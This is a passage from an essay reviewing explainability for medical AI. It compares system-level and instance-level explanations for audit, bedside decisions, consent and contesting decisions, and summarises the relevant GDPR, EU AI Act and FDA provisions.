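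If there is a real trade-off, Grote would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals over one that usually performs brilliantly but can fail badly. That preference is reasonable, but a hospital still has to test whether a model is steady, because even a readable formula can fail when the patient population changes.

Cinà and colleagues also prefer simple models where possible, but want researchers to keep improving post hoc methods. They consider seven criticisms of explainable AI and find none decisive. Researchers often misuse p-values too, they argue, but this is not a good argument for abandoning significance tests. They also point out that medicine does not treat every tool like a drug. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because the user has to know how it can go wrong.

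The comparison with p-values shows that misuse alone is not a reason to abandon a method, but not that explanations do more good than harm, which a hospital needs to know before displaying them. Cinà and colleagues are suitably cautious about regulation, and suggest letting developers choose an explanation method but requiring them to justify the choice. They also accept that explanations may be unnecessary for software that speeds up image reconstruction, but might be needed for software that predicts complications.

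### How a system was built and tested

Theunissen and Browning think doctors most need a good reason to rely on the tool in their own clinic, which neither accuracy scores nor post hoc explanations provide. Their "institutional explanation" would explain the system in use, including what the developers wanted it to do, whose data they used, how they tested it with clinicians and when someone will check it again. They compare this with surgery, where patients accept a consent form because they already trust the training, certification and supervision of surgeons. The form would do little to reassure someone without that trust.

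They apply the idea to the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. A feature attribution would have correctly identified asthma as a reason for the low score, but doctors would have been just as puzzled, because no single feature recorded the aggressive treatment these patients received. The doctors needed to know that the model predicted deaths under usual care.

That is right, but someone has to notice a pattern before anyone can explain it. The developers of a neural network could thoroughly document their data and tests without ever noticing the asthma pattern.

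Institutional explanations can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when the alternatives were also poor, but that hospitals should no longer have relied on the model without independent tests eight months later, when the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had all changed. An explanation of one patient's score would not have shown that the model needed testing.

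The proposal's main weakness is that much of the information would come from the developer, who has an interest in making it reassuring. Hospitals would need an outside auditor to check it.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly want explanations about the patient in front of them. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI. Twelve stressed instance-level explanation, such as which features mattered, how certain the output was and which earlier cases were similar. Six stressed system-level explanation, such as the model's general logic and when it makes mistakes. Four of these studies stressed both, eight only the instance level and two only the system level.

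These numbers are a weak guide to what medicine should require. They count the studies that raised a topic but don't measure how much it mattered to participants. Some participants were not clinicians, since one of the four studies in both groups interviewed people who build models in several industries. Liu and colleagues also put a model's reliability and the source of its data in separate categories, although both are facts about the whole system. Counting them as system-level would make the gap look smaller.

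*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff who had tried a system with explanations, often a prototype. In nine studies, staff wanted explanations to check the output, and in eight they wanted information they could act on. Participants in two studies cared only about the output, and one doctor said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." In two other studies, some participants also wanted to understand the model as a whole. In one of these, people who knew more about predictive models wanted more information.

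Clinicians may need system-level information even when they do not ask for it. In one study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, doctors saw a severity score for a chest X-ray on the same screen as the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They wrongly assumed that the score took all of these into account. To interpret even one score, they needed to know which inputs the model used.

Giving staff some of the explanations they ask for can also be risky. Staff in several studies wanted to see which features they could change through treatment, but Van Dort and colleagues note that most of the models and explanations were not designed for this. A feature that raises a score may not cause the illness. Staff were also more willing to accept explanations that matched what they already believed, so an explanation could be popular without helping anyone find a fault.

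*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) compared three instance-level methods in interviews with 15 German cardiovascular professionals. Most preferred SHAP for its intuitive chart. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions, and found Anchors too superficial. In four studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, however, participants had trouble understanding SHAP. The German example used only seven clinical measurements for one standardised patient, which may have made the chart unusually easy to read. The interviews did not compare these methods with system-level information, so they cannot show which level participants would have preferred. The study recommends a quick overview with more detail on request, which hospital staff in the review also wanted.

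### Matching the explanation to the purpose

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, argue that the reason for wanting an explanation should decide what to explain. They give three reasons: checking a model for properties such as fairness or robustness; managing social interaction, such as justifying a decision to a patient; and discovering something new. For checks and discoveries, they prioritize how accurately an explanation describes the model, and for social purposes, how easy it is to understand.

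The advice about social purposes could do harm. Patients would easily understand the surrogate's explanation of their fall-prevention flags, but if a hospital gave it to them, some might stop taking a medicine they need. An explanation for a patient can be much shorter than one for a developer, but it still has to be true of the model.

Markus and colleagues suspect that instance-level explanations often suit healthcare better, but they leave the choice to the developer. Four common purposes call for different choices:

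| Purpose | What the person needs to find out | Most useful level |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Which patients does the model fail, and why? | System |
| Bedside decision | How much weight does this output deserve? | System first, then instance |
| Consent | What are the likely benefits and harms, and what part did the software play? | Mainly the system in use |
| Contesting a decision | What led to this result, and was it correct and fair? | Instance first, then system |

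**Audit.** An auditor needs to examine the whole system because a fault may affect patients whose explanations nobody has read. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, often overestimated it in people with darker skin. A single reading gave no sign of this, and researchers found the error by comparing readings with blood tests across groups. Auditors can also compare a model's error rates between groups without any explanation method. If they find a difference, explanations can help them look for the cause.

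Before using a model for bedside decisions, a doctor needs to know which inputs it uses, which patients its developers tested it on and where it tends to fail. Training can cover this. An instance-level explanation can then help the doctor spot a wrong input or see what would change the score.

In an emergency, there may be no time for this. Hildt discusses a randomised trial of the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest software, which gives no reasons for its alerts. The alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests dispatchers recognised, and dispatchers seem to have often disregarded them. Hildt suggests the lack of explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and false alarms, but no study has investigated the reasons. A dispatcher could not study a chart during the call. Showing the dispatcher which of the caller's words triggered the alert might be quick enough, if the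 software could identify them faithfully.

**Consent.** Patients have never had to understand how a treatment works before they agree to it. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often treat illnesses with no known cause. They argue that a doctor with other evidence for a treatment can explain the recommendation without the software's reasons, and that a doctor without such evidence could not assess those reasons anyway. The second claim goes too far, because a doctor without other evidence could still notice from those reasons that the software had used the wrong tumour size.

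Theunissen and Browning describe a woman who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Software predicted that another round would make her cancer significantly less likely to return, and the medical staff pressed her to accept. They could not answer several questions, mostly about the system as a whole: how it was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, which factors it considered and when anyone had last evaluated it.

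She also needed to know how large the benefit was likely to be. If another round reduced the risk of recurrence from 20% to 10%, it would prevent one recurrence for every ten patients treated. If it reduced the risk from 4% to 2%, it would prevent one for every 50. Both halve the risk, but a patient might reasonably accept treatment in the first case and refuse it in the second. A list of influential features would not help her make that choice.

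**Contesting a decision.** Suppose a hospital uses the four-patient model to offer a pharmacist's visit to everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. A frail patient whose record doesn't list the drug gets a score of 40% and no visit. An instance-level explanation would show that the score would have been 60% if the record had listed the drug. If the patient does take the drug, they can ask the hospital to correct the record. If the record is right, the patient can object only to the model or the threshold, so they need to know how the hospital chose each one and how each affects other patients.

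Blackman and Veerapen think that patients keep their right to appeal if a person makes the decision with the software's help. This is true if the person had their own reasons for the decision, but if the person simply followed the software's score, the patient also needs to know the reasons for that score.

### Legal duties to explain

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). It ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result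 might be. This duty is mainly to explain individual decisions, and it does not normally cover a tool whose output a doctor weighs independently.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns explanations of the whole system. It requires developers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, including the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right applies to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as emergency triage, but not to medical devices in general.

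*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses, on which Article 86 depends, now start on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, updated in January 2026, covers explanations of both the whole system and individual recommendations. Software does not count as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets certain other conditions. The FDA recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation, as well as the patient information behind a recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, even if its developers explain it well.
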